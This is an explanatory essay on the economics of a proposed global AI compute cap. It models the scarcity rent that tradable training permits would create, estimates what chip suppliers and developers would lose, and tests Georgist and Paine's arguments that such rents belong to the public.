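# Who owns the scarcity rents created by a global AI compute cap

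## How a compute cap creates a rent

A global AI compute cap would set a binding limit on the total computing power that developers worldwide may use to train advanced AI in a given period, such as a year. If governments agreed on such a limit and enforced it, some developers who wanted to train would have to go without. The right to train would then be worth money, much like a taxi licence in a city that issues fewer of them than drivers want. Economists call this value a scarcity rent. It comes from the limit rather than from anything the recipient made, and somebody will receive it whether or not the treaty names an owner. The market behind it is big, with spending on AI chips and their data centres approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a survey of who has the world's AI chips.

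### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chip-hours, one chip working for one hour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. This includes both the initial training on huge datasets and later fine-tuning. Running a finished model to answer users is called inference, and a cap on training would not limit it.

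Regulators who want to limit AI tend to choose compute because the other inputs are so hard to control; an algorithm, for example, can be emailed. Chips are physical objects, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that a leading developer needs tens of thousands of them, too many to buy or run unnoticed. Very few companies can make them, and some steps of the supply chain depend on a single company. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes much the same case, and Christoph adds in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud companies already track usage to the chip-hour for billing.

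A regulator can also ignore hobbyists and watch the large sites, because small clusters take too long to train leading models. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, performs 989 trillion operations a second at the standard precision. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, a scale that leading models had already passed by 2025. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have countries move every cluster bigger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities within 120 days and update a register of them at least every 90 days.

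Finding out what the chips were doing is harder, because the same chip can both train models and serve customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its chip type and hours, convert the hours to a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and have an independent auditor check the result. They admit they have no precise definition of work that makes AI more capable. In the paper's supplements, they argue that this basic method would not hold up against companies trying to cheat, though extra measures might keep the error to about 6%. That estimate rests on argument and comes from a proposal less than a month old, so it deserves limited weight, but it suggests that the obstacle to a cap is mostly political.

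### The caps on offer

No binding global cap exists in December 2026, and none looks close. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, complains that the limits now under discussion are promises by a handful of companies. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and that the executive who had proposed pacing the industry conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be out of reach. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but that does not limit training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, still describes an international slowdown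 as something to "try very hard to negotiate".

There are a few kinds of proposed compute cap. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for any above 10^22. "Global compute cap" sometimes means this kind of limit, as in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, which uses the phrase for a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold. A cap on total compute limits the sum of all runs but not the size of any one run.

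Larsen and Dean, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making its models more capable, using 15% as an example. An earlier proposal from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would set minimum shares for other uses, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety work done in the open.

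A cap can also use tradable permits, each of which is the right to use one unit of capped compute (pollution laws call this an allowance). The rent is easiest to see in this design because permits put a price on it. In Christoph's scheme, a regulator fixes the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a period, and developers must hold permits for what they use, which they can buy and sell. The number of permits a run needs would also depend on its risk. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a version from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots and sell the permits to the highest bidder. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping inference only.

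### A worked example

This example uses an invented market in which compute comes in large units and prices are in millions of dollars. The figures were chosen to keep the sums round, and none is an estimate of the real market.

Let Q be the number of units of compute that developers use in a year. The demand price, the most that any buyer would pay for the last unit, is 300 − 2Q. It falls as Q rises because the most valuable projects get compute first. The supply price, the least that a supplier would accept for the last unit, is 50 + 0.5Q. It covers chips, buildings, electricity and a normal return for investors, and it rises with Q because suppliers use the cheapest sites and power first.

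Without a cap, developers keep buying until the most they will pay for another unit falls to the price suppliers require. Setting 300 − 2Q equal to 50 + 0.5Q gives Q = 100 and a price of $100 million a unit.

Now suppose a treaty caps use at 60 units and issues 60 permits. At that quantity, buyers would pay 300 − 120, or $180 million, for a unit that costs 50 + 30, or $80 million, to supply. In an ordinary market, suppliers would build more until that gap closed. Under the cap they can still build more, but nobody can train on the added compute without a permit. Developers therefore bid up the price of a permit until it equals the gap, $100 million.

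| | No cap | Cap of 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Units used in a year | 100 | 60 |
| What buyers pay for a unit, permit included | $100m | $180m |
| What it costs to supply the last unit | $100m | $80m |
| Price of a permit | none | $100m |
| Scarcity rent in a year | none | $6bn |

The scarcity rent is the permit price multiplied by the number of permits, so 60 × $100 million, or $6 billion a year. (That a permit costs exactly what a unit of compute cost before the cap is an accident of the round numbers.)

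The total rent is $6 billion regardless of who gets the permits first. If a public body sells them, it collects $100 million for each. If it gives them away, a developer with a free permit pays $80 million for a unit worth at least $180 million to bidders, and can either use the permit or sell it for $100 million. A treaty that left out ownership would therefore leave the rent with whoever ended up holding the permits.

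This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the cap is enforced, because a permit is worth little to a developer who can train without one. The other is that suppliers compete, which is doubtful in this industry.

### Other reasons for high profits

Some firms already profit from AI, and under a cap much of their profit would still come from other sources. Anyone who wants to claim the scarcity rent, for the public or for anybody else, has to be able to distinguish it from those other profits.

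The $80 million supply price in the example already includes the ordinary return on chips. Some suppliers earn more than that. The first unit costs only about $50 million to provide, so its owner keeps $30 million when units sell for $80 million. But that owner kept about $50 million before the cap, when units sold for $100 million. The gain comes from having a cheap site, and the cap reduces it. A general shortage of chips can also raise returns. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% during the year, with no cap in force anywhere, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. New building can relieve that kind of shortage, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but more building would not lower the price of a permit.

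Monopoly profit is harder to separate from the scarcity rent. A dominant chipmaker can charge more than its costs with or without a cap, by selling fewer chips than a competitive industry would. Under a cap, it could also capture some of the permits' value. Developers in the example will pay $180 million for a unit of compute and its permit. If a dominant supplier raised its price from $80 million to $130 million, a permit would fetch only $50 million. Permit sales would then raise $3 billion instead of $6 billion, and the supplier would receive the difference. Customers who already own chips can undercut the chipmaker, but this protection weakens as their chips age. The concentration that Heim and colleagues count as an advantage for enforcement therefore makes the rent harder to collect, and owning the permits may not be enough to secure it.

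The reward for a better algorithm is also separate from the scarcity rent. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a developer a year ahead of its rivals pays the same price for a permit and gets three times as much out of it. The extra profit is a return on research, some of which the developer would earn in an uncapped market too. But the cap affects the size of that return, because efficiency becomes one of the few ways left to pull ahead, which makes a good algorithm more valuable. Once every developer has the algorithm, the permit price could rise because each unit of compute does more, or fall because a developer with a fixed goal needs fewer units.

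### Caps that put no price on the rent

A ceiling on the size of a training run can create a rent even though it involves no permits that anyone can sell. The MIRI draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations but leave existing models in service. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that threshold by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, but the owner of a closed one could charge customers more because no newcomer could lawfully train a rival at the same scale.

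Permission to train could also be valuable below the ceiling. A run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse. The treaty's technical body could also make exceptions, some of them above the ceiling, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Each approval or exception would be worth whatever its holder would have paid for it. Suppose a regulator in the invented market gave 60 free approvals, which could not be resold, to the developers with the most valuable projects. Those developers would receive the same $6 billion as profit. If some approvals went to weaker projects instead, part of that value would be lost, because the holders could not sell to anyone with a better use. In either case, there would be no permit price, so outsiders would have to infer the rent from profits and share prices,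 or from how hard firms lobbied for approval.

A rule limiting each firm to using 15% of its compute to make its models more capable would also create a rent, but a less visible one. The rule would in effect give firms free permission to do this work in proportion to their size. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI could therefore use about 255,000 for capabilities research, and xAI 90,000 to 105,000. A firm that wanted to use more could do so only by acquiring more compute overall, and for every extra unit it used for capabilities research, it would need nearly six more for other work. Part of the permission's value would then be included in the price of chips, where it would look like an ordinary return.

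### Who might own the rent

The rent could belong to everyone, to states, or to incumbents, meaning the firms that already own chips or train advanced AI when the cap begins. The case for everyone is that the rent comes from a rule that binds the whole world, so no smaller group has earned it. States can reply that they make and enforce the rule, and that the data centres stand on their territory. Incumbents can point to the money they have already spent because they expected to be free to train.

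Before anyone could be paid, negotiators would have to estimate how large the rent is and how much existing firms stand to lose. They would then have to decide whether the rent belongs to the public, whether the public means everyone on Earth, and what is owed to firms that already hold compute. After that, they could choose between auctioning the permits and giving them away by some rule, and decide which body sells them and holds the money. Finally, they would have to work out how to pay the money out and how to stop later governments and firms from undoing the arrangement.

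## Estimating the rent and what existing firms would lose

Negotiators could estimate the rent in four steps: define what the cap covers, estimate the demand and supply prices at each quantity, subtract the supply price from the demand price at the capped quantity to get the permit price, and multiply that price by the number of permits. They could use the same estimates to work out what chip owners and AI developers would lose, which matters because those firms will ask for compensation.

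The estimates depend heavily on what is capped. A cap on all AI compute would leave surplus chips idle. Under a cap on training alone, owners could use those chips to serve customers, so chip rental prices would fall less and a permit would also be worth less. Developers would also look for ways to substitute unlimited inference for limited training, for example by letting a finished model work longer on each question, and the better this worked, the less they would pay for a permit.

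Estimating the two prices is the hard part, because most compute has no public price. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) described an AI company executive phoning Amazon or CoreWeave, a firm that rents out chips, for a quote. Auctionomics, auction theorist Paul Milgrom's company, was then working on an exchange where buyers could bid for combinations of chips and hours. Such bids would help a great deal, since they show what buyers would pay at quantities other than today's. Without them, an analyst sees roughly one point, where demand and supply meet, and has to guess how steeply each price changes on either side of it. The guess gets worse as the cap gets tighter, because a 95% cut, unlike a 10% cut, would take the market far from any conditions it has already been through.

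### The rent at four caps

In the invented market, the demand price is 300 − 2Q and the supply price is 50 + 0.5Q, both in millions of dollars. At a cap of Q units, a permit costs the difference, 250 − 2.5Q, and the total rent is Q × (250 − 2.5Q).

| Cap (units a year) | Cut from 100 units | Permit price | Rent | Suppliers' loss | Hold-harmless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | $100m | $6.0bn | $1.6bn | 27% |
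| 50 | 50% | $125m | $6.25bn | $1.9bn | 30% |
| 20 | 80% | $200m | $4.0bn | $2.4bn | 60% |
| 5 | 95% | $237.5m | $1.2bn | $2.5bn | 210% |

As the cap tightens, the rent rises and then falls, because each permit becomes more expensive but there are fewer of them. Lowering the cap from 60 units to 59 removes a permit worth $100 million and adds $2.5 million to the price of each remaining permit, or $147.5 million in all, so the rent rises. Lowering it from 20 to 19 removes a permit worth $200 million and adds only $47.5 million to the value of the rest, so the rent falls.

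If supply and demand curves are straight lines, the rent always peaks when the cap cuts the quantity of compute sold to half its uncapped level. Real demand is unlikely to be a straight line. If a few developers would pay almost anything for the last units of training compute, the rent could keep rising as the cap tightens well beyond that level.

### What suppliers lose

Suppliers here are whoever provides the compute, including chipmakers and data centre owners. At a cap of 60 units, they sell each unit for $80 million instead of $100 million, which costs them $1.2 billion. They also lose $0.4 billion in profit on the 40 units they no longer sell, an average of $10 million each.

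That total of $1.6 billion is 27% of the $6 billion rent. If suppliers got 16 of the 60 permits free and sold them, they would be as well off as before the cap. This 27% is the suppliers' hold-harmless share, the fraction of permits whose value would just cover a group's losses.

A general formula shows what the share depends on. Let b be the slope of demand (2 in the example), d the slope of supply (0.5), Q₀ the quantity without a cap (100) and r the proportional cut. Demand and supply meet at Q₀, so after a cut of rQ₀ the gap between them is (b + d)rQ₀. That is the permit price, and there are (1 − r)Q₀ permits:

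Rent = (b + d) × r(1 − r) × Q₀²

The price that suppliers receive falls by drQ₀. They lose all of that on the (1 − r)Q₀ units they still sell and, on average, half of it on the rQ₀ units they no longer sell:

Suppliers' loss = drQ₀ × [(1 − r)Q₀ + rQ₀/2] = d × r(1 − r/2) × Q₀²

Dividing the loss by the rent gives:

Hold-harmless share = [d/(b + d)] × (1 − r/2)/(1 − r)

The first factor is the share of the permit price that suppliers bear through lower prices. In the example, a permit costs $100 million at a cap of 60 and the supply price has fallen by $20 million, so the share is 20%. This share would be smaller if suppliers could easily cut back, and larger if they were stuck with what they had built.

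The second factor depends only on the depth of the cut. It is 1.33 for a 40% cut, 1.5 for a 50% cut, 3 for an 80% cut and 10.5 for a 95% cut. Under a very deep cap, the permits are therefore worth less than the suppliers' losses, even if suppliers get all of them free. In the example, this happens once the cap falls below about 11 units. As the cap tightens, the suppliers' loss rises towards, but never exceeds, the $2.5 billion of profit they started with, while the rent shrinks towards zero. Different slopes would change the cap at which the losses overtake the rent, but there would still be such a cap.

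This is a problem for anyone who wants a near-ban and hopes to win the industry's acceptance with permits. Under a cap that tight, governments would have to compensate firms from general taxation or not at all. Whether firms are owed compensation is a separate question.

### Chips already paid for

The supply price includes the cost of chips and buildings, so the figures so far apply to a market that has had several years to adjust. When a cap begins, the chips already exist, and an owner with idle chips will rent them out at any price above the cost of running them.

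That cost is low. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that in the United States, electricity costs less than 5% of its revenue. They also cite an estimate from the investment firm New Street Research that annual depreciation on chips and servers is about seven times the electricity bill.

Suppose that all 100 units of the invented market already exist and that each costs $10 million a year to run. Before the cap, owners charged $100 million a year for each unit and kept $90 million, or $9 billion in all, which they planned to use to recover what they had paid for the chips. A cap of 60 units then takes effect and covers every use. Because owners of 100 units are competing to supply 60, the rental price drops to the $10 million running cost, and they lose the whole $9 billion.

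Buyers would still pay $180 million for a unit with its permit, so the permit price rises to $170 million and the rent to $10.2 billion. The hold-harmless share is 88%, compared with 27% in the long run. At a cap of 20 it is 180%, so the permits could not cover the early losses, even though the long-run share at that cap is only 60%. The permit costs $70 million more than in the long run only because chip owners receive $70 million less for each unit they rent out.

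Two things could reduce the loss. First, chips wear out, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a useful life of four years in one of their cost breakdowns. Owners would stop replacing chips until the surplus had gone, and rental prices would then recover. Second, the cap might limit only training. If inference customers would then take the spare 40 units at $80 million each, owners would lose $20 million a unit on 100 units. The first year's claim would be $2 billion instead of $9 billion, and the share would be 33%.

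### What developers lose

At a cap of 60, developers who have to buy permits lose four times as much as suppliers, because demand in this market is four times as steep as supply. They pay $180 million instead of $100 million for each of 60 units, which costs them an extra $4.8 billion. They also give up 40 units that were worth, on average, $40 million more to them than they cost, which adds $1.6 billion and brings their total loss to $6.4 billion.

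The formula for buyers is the same except that b/(b + d) replaces d/(b + d). Since those two fractions add up to one, repaying both groups would take (1 − r/2)/(1 − r) of the permits, which is always more than 100%. At a cap of 60 it is 133%, because the losses are $8 billion and the rent is only $6 billion. Nobody receives the other $2 billion, which is the value of training that no longer happens and the economic cost of whatever safety the cap provides.

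Developers would not necessarily bear all of their $6.4 billion. Those that could raise prices would pass part of it on to their customers, so a developer's permit bill is a poor measure of its lost profit.

Some of the largest firms both own chips and use them. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and it trains its own models on its own chips. A fall in rental prices would cost Google nothing on the chips it uses itself, because it doesn't rent them out. It would lose if it had to pay for permits or drop projects that were no longer worth the price. If Google sought compensation based on the market rent of all its chips, part of the claim would be for losses it had not suffered.

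### The carbon precedent

Economists have studied a similar problem for carbon dioxide. Bovenberg and Goulder (2001), in *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, tested what would happen if the American government gave firms a dollar of relief, for instance through lower corporate taxes, for every dollar of carbon tax they paid. Profits and share values would end up well above their levels without any climate policy, because producers could shift most of the tax burden onto consumers.

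Bovenberg and Goulder simulated the whole economy over time with a general equilibrium model, in which a change in one market affects prices in the others. They found that a government could protect the energy industries' profits without adding much to the cost of the policy.

Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2010) studied permits directly in *Impacts of alternative emissions allowance allocation methods under a federal cap-and-trade program*. Their model also covers the whole US economy. They modeled with particular care how capital moves and builds up, because profits suffer when a plant or mine cannot quickly be put to another use. They found that giving away fewer than 15% of the permits was generally enough to protect profits in the industries the cap would have hit hardest.

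Their figure is lower than any in the table, which is encouraging for a moderate compute cap but much less informative about a severe one. Suppose 15% of the permits would compensate suppliers for a 20% cut in emissions. With linear supply and demand curves, suppliers would then be bearing about 13% of the permit price. If chip suppliers bore the same 13%, they would need 40% of the permits after an 80% cut, and 140% after a 95% cut. Even an industry that could pass on as much of its burden as the carbon industries did in the model could not be fully compensated with permits after a 95% cut.

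There are other reasons not to apply the 15% directly to a compute cap. An economy-wide carbon scheme would cover so much activity that the total value of its permits is large relative to the profits of the few industries that suffer most. Under a compute cap, the firms with losses would make up much of the market. Households also find it hard to do without electricity, whereas a company that uses AI can often make do with an older model. Finally, a sector might break even on average while a heavily indebted data centre firm within it went bankrupt.

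### If the treaty names no owner

If a treaty did not say who owned the permits, who received the rent would depend on what the permission to train was attached to. If it were attached to particular data centres, their owners could charge developers the full $180 million a unit. At a cap of 60, suppliers as a group would then make $6.9 billion a year, up from $2.5 billion before the cap. That is a gain of $4.4 billion, compared with a loss of $1.6 billion under the same cap if they had to compete for permit holders' business.

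If permission went to developers instead, those who received it would rent chips for $80 million a unit, $20 million less than they used to pay. Assuming permission covered the 60 most valuable units of training, those developers would gain $1.2 billion, and developers without permission would lose $1.6 billion.

The lucky developers would gain more if they could also raise their prices, but that looks difficult at present. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that the leading labs' prices barely covered their variable costs, which is close to the textbook case where rivals with near-identical products undercut each other until nobody makes a profit. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, add that customers can switch provider by changing a setting, and that free-to-download models limit what anyone can charge. They compare the price of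 the most used Chinese model, $1.15 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill), with the $25 charged for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A cap would weaken this competition. Korinek and Vipra's evidence for it includes xAI, which got a model into the top three within 17 months of its founding. Under a cap, a newcomer could not do that without permission to train. They expect the cost of training to push the industry towards a few large firms even without a cap. Existing free models would continue to hold down prices for the work they can do, but competition would mostly stop holding down prices for abilities that only the newest models have.

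Chipmakers start from a stronger position but would fare worse under a cap. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the profits from today's shortage go mainly to Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and three makers of memory chips. A cap would reduce chip sales by more than it reduced the use of compute. In the invented market, if chips last four years and are evenly spread in age, owners replace 25 units' worth a year. After a cap of 60 on all uses, they would order nothing for about 19 months while the surplus wore out, and then 15 units' worth a year. Real chipmakers also depend on growth, which such a cap would end. A dominant chipmaker that survived until the surplus was gone could then raise its prices to take some of the rent.

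### Whether a cap works like a cartel

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to sell less so that the price goes up. A compute cap also restricts quantity and raises the price, as critics can fairly point out. Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?*, an economics newsletter article, makes this charge against a milder policy, the US government checks on new AI models that began in June 2026. An executive order set up a nominally voluntary 30-day government review before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models it had already launched, and Anthropic restored access from July.

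According to the newsletter, the security worries are real, but slowing the arrival of better and cheaper models also lets existing data centres earn money for longer, much as oil producers support prices by controlling how fast they pump.

The charge can be tested in the invented market, where a cartel that controlled all supply would sell about 56 units and make $6.94 billion a year. A cap of 60 units, with every permit given to suppliers, would make them $6.90 billion. Intentionally or not, the treaty would give suppliers over 99% of what a perfect cartel could earn. International inspectors would also stop suppliers from secretly selling more than they agreed to, which is the problem that breaks up most cartels.

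But the result depends on who gets the permits and how tight the cap is. If a public body auctioned the permits, suppliers' profits would fall from $2.5 billion to $0.9 billion, whereas a cartel aims to raise its members' profits. With a cap of 5 units, suppliers would make less than half of their original profit even if they got all the permits free. These figures would be the same even if the motive for the cap were sincerely safety. The cartel charge is therefore strong against a moderate cap with free permits for incumbents, but very weak against an auctioned cap or a near-ban.

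Divergent Compute offers thin evidence that the American checks have already worked this way. It reports that the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling about fiftyfold a year but fell only about 6% in the first part of 2026, and it lists several other possible causes, including the cost of hardware. It also cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, and notes record lobbying in early 2026, when Anthropic spent $1.6 million in a quarter and OpenAI $1.0 million. Those are small sums for such companies, and the lobbying topics the companies disclosed included government procurement, on which any supplier might lobby.

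The newsletter said it would drop the theory if prices began falling quickly again. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported at the end of November that token prices and chip rents had moved in opposite directions during the year. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reported that token prices were the ones that fell. That counts somewhat against the theory, though neither report shows how fast the price of a fixed level of ability is now falling.

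### Prices in 2026

Real prices can replace only a few of the invented ones, and estimates of even a chip's current rent differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two figures for Nvidia's H100 in mid-October. An index of transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate, from 36 listings, was $3.53. The research firm SemiAnalysis tries to reconcile such differences. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and resellers, which its analysts combine with their own surveys of contracts.

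Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Renting that many for a year would cost about $41 billion at the transaction price and $53 billion at the advertised price. If OpenAI could use only 15% of them to improve its models, as in Larsen and Dean's example, that share would be worth between $6.1 billion and $7.9 billion a year at those prices.

Sources disagree on whether chip rental prices are rising or falling. In early December, CFi.CN reported that the hourly price of Nvidia's newer B200 had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months on one index, though SemiAnalysis's index showed a smaller rise. Days earlier, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) had described SpaceX cutting its prices for chips of the same Blackwell generation from $15.50 to about $11 as Anthropic returned some of them. The Information's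 *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers wondered whether some start-ups had committed to too much capacity. These accounts may describe different contracts and parts of the market. Even so, analysts who chose different accounts as the starting point for a treaty would have reached different answers.

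A second problem is that current rents are far above the long-run cost of supply. CFi.CN estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months. If chips last four years, much of the present rent must be temporary profit from the shortage. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe the same shortage in chip manufacturing, where AI chips took 9% of TSMC's most sought-after production line in 2025 and were on course to take 60% in 2026. They say that TSMC and Nvidia ration supply instead of charging as much as customers would pay.

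So a firm that measured its losses from a cap against 2026 rents would overstate them by counting profits it could not have expected to keep. Rationing also means observed prices understate what some buyers would pay, so using those prices would make the estimated rent too small. Both errors would make the hold-harmless share look larger than it is.

The best-documented worldwide figure is still the capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year, about $670 billion of it by America's biggest technology companies, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That money buys chips that will last several years and be used for much more than training models, so it is only a loose guide to annual spending on training. The table below is based on a guess that developers would spend $100 billion a year on the capped kind of compute if there were no cap, and on a cap that cuts the quantity by 40%.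 How strongly buyers react to price varies across the table, while a 1% higher price always brings out 2% more supply, as in the invented market.

| Fall in purchases when the price rises 1% | Rent in a year | Hold-harmless share for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $108bn | 15% |
| 0.5% (as in the invented market) | $60bn | 27% |
| 1% | $36bn | 44% |

Suppliers lose $16 billion in every row because their loss depends only on the supply side and the depth of the cut. The rent triples as buyers become more desperate. It seems possible that the $100 billion is three times too high or too low, in which case the rent from a 40% cut could be anywhere from $12 billion to more than $300 billion a year. The range would be wider for a deeper cut, since nobody has seen how developers behave when compute is that scarce.

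Growth would soon make any estimate out of date. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016. In the invented market, if every unit became worth $100 million more to buyers, the permit price at a cap of 60 would double to $200 million and the rent to $12 billion. Suppliers' losses would rise from $1.6 billion to $4 billion, because without the cap they would then sell 140 units instead of 100. The hold-harmless share would rise only from 27% to 33%, so once the early surplus of chips had worn out, negotiators would be more likely to agree on a fraction of the permits than on a sum of money.

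## Testing the Georgist claim that the rent belongs to the public

The best-known argument for treating a scarcity rent as public property is about land. The American writer Henry George made it in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), and his followers, known as Georgists, have since extended it to radio frequencies, fishing quotas and rights to pollute. If the argument also holds for compute permits, a treaty that gave AI firms free permits would give away public money.

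### George's argument

George makes his moral case in a chapter called *The Injustice of Private Property in Land* and explains where land gets its value in another, *The Proposition Tried by the Canons of Taxation*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves, so they own what they make and may sell it or give it away. Nothing else gives anyone a rightful title.
2. Nobody made land, so nobody can rightfully shut others out of it, and everyone has an equal right to use it.
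3. Land becomes valuable because a community grows up around it, and not because of anything its owner does.
4. The rent of land, as distinct from the return on buildings and other improvements, is therefore public revenue.

George wanted to tax away the rent without evicting anyone, since farmers need secure possession to get the benefit of their work. Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* describes his plan as a single tax equal to the full rental value of unimproved land, with every other tax abolished.

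One argument for public ownership of the rent is that everyone has an equal right to what nature provides. The other is that the community should receive the value it created. George could use both arguments for land, but only the second applies to a compute permit, because a permit owes its value to other people and is not a gift of nature.

George also argued that a tax on land rent does no economic damage. When Egypt's ruler taxed date trees, farmers cut them down, but a tax twice as large on the land had no such effect. Permits resemble land because the treaty fixes their number. In the invented market, a public body could charge $100 million for each of the 60 permits and developers would still use 60 units. If it charged $110 million, they would use only 56. George likewise said a land tax was harmless only up to the full rent. But showing that the public could collect the rent without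 economic damage does not show that it has a right to the money.

### Paine's earlier version

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American and French revolutions, had made a similar argument more than eighty years before. In *Agrarian Justice*, he started from the principle that nobody born after civilisation began should be worse off than they would have been before it. He held that the earth was originally common property. Farming made it far more productive but also introduced private ownership of land, which he reckoned had dispossessed more than half the people of every nation. He proposed that owners keep the value of their improvements but pay a "ground-rent" for the land itself.

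Nobody could separate the value of the land itself from the value of its improvements, so Paine settled for a fraction. He thought cultivation had multiplied the value of land by ten, and he proposed taking a tenth of what people left at death, with an extra charge when the heirs were not direct descendants. Prime Minister William Pitt had put England's national capital at £1.3 billion. Paine reckoned that a thirtieth of it, about £43 million, changed hands through death each year, and that his tax would raise about £5.7 million from this. That would pay everyone £15 on turning 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Rich people would qualify too, because Paine saw the money as compensation for a lost inheritance rather than charity.

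With a permit market, negotiators would not have to guess, as Paine did, how much of an asset's value people produced. In the hypothetical market, developers pay $80 million for a unit of compute and $100 million for permission to use it, so the produced and unproduced parts have separate prices.

Paine's tax fell on money and goods as well as land, so he needed a different argument for taxing those. He wrote that a person alone on an island could never get rich, so anyone who accumulates wealth owes part of it back to society. This argument applies to nearly every fortune and gives no way to work out how much is owed. George limited the public's claim to the value of land and other natural monopolies, which he thought the community created. He thought that what people earned by their own work was theirs.

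### From land to licences

The economist Mason Gaffney thought Georgists had defined land too narrowly. In *Land as a Distinctive Factor of Production* (extract published online in 2025), he counts the radio spectrum and airport landing slots as land. In *Hidden Taxable Capacity of Land* (2008), he adds fishing quotas, pollution permits, satellite orbits, and licences to sell alcohol or drive a taxi.

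Several of these rents look much like the rent a compute cap would create. American fishing quotas limit the catch, and people who hold them without fishing commonly lease them out for 50% to 75% of what the working boats bring in. A liquor licence in Riverside County traded for $70,000. Gaffney argues that the public should collect such sums, including the value of any "grandfather" right that lets existing users keep doing what the law now forbids newcomers to do.

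His reason for counting licences as land is less convincing. He treats a licence as a restriction on all the land in the issuing government's territory because it is valid only there. But nearly every law applies only within a territory, and by this reasoning a medical degree would count partly as land wherever the law requires one to practise.

Gaffney makes a better argument in a satire on air pollution. The air quality regulator for greater Los Angeles had given tradable pollution rights to firms with a record of polluting, so he claims to have offered to refrain from emitting millions of tons himself, at half the refineries' price, before officials hung up on him. The satire's point is that a pollution right is worth money only because everyone without one has to hold back unpaid, which is true whether or not air counts as land.

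### Applying the premises to a permit

George's principle that people own what they make gives a permit holder no claim to the permit's value, because the holder did not make the cap. Governments made it, so they could fairly charge for negotiating and enforcing it. But the cost of that work would justify only a fee, not the whole rent, just as someone who drains a swamp earns the value of the drainage but not of the land.

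George's premise that the community creates the value of land fits permits even better. He observed that if the people of a city scattered, its land would become worthless. A permit's price depends on the cap and on other people obeying it, so if governments repealed the cap or stopped enforcing it, the price would fall from $100 million to nothing, however well the permit's holder had behaved.

If restraint earns the rent, firms that stop training seem to have a better claim to it than a retired teacher does. Most people were never going to train an advanced AI model, so they give up nothing in practice when a treaty forbids it. In the invented market, developers and suppliers lose $2 billion of value on the 40 units that nobody uses any more.

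A Georgist can reply that George never based people's shares of the rent on their contribution. He held that the poorest baby born in London has as much right to the Duke of Westminster's estates as the duke's eldest son, though the baby has done nothing to make them valuable. The reply is good for land, but it relies on everyone's equal right to nature. To use it for compute, a Georgist has to either explain why a permit should count as something nature provided or find another basis for equal shares.

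### The objection that a permit is a legal creation

One objection to the Georgist claim is that land existed before there were any laws about it, while compute permits exist only because a treaty creates them, and the treaty's members could double the number next year. *A Georgist Approach to Emissions Rights* (2024), an essay on how to share out carbon permits, gives this objection some extra force. It says that natural resources are scarce in a special sense because their supply is fixed independently of anything people do. Compute permits are not scarce in that sense, because their supply depends entirely on what people do.

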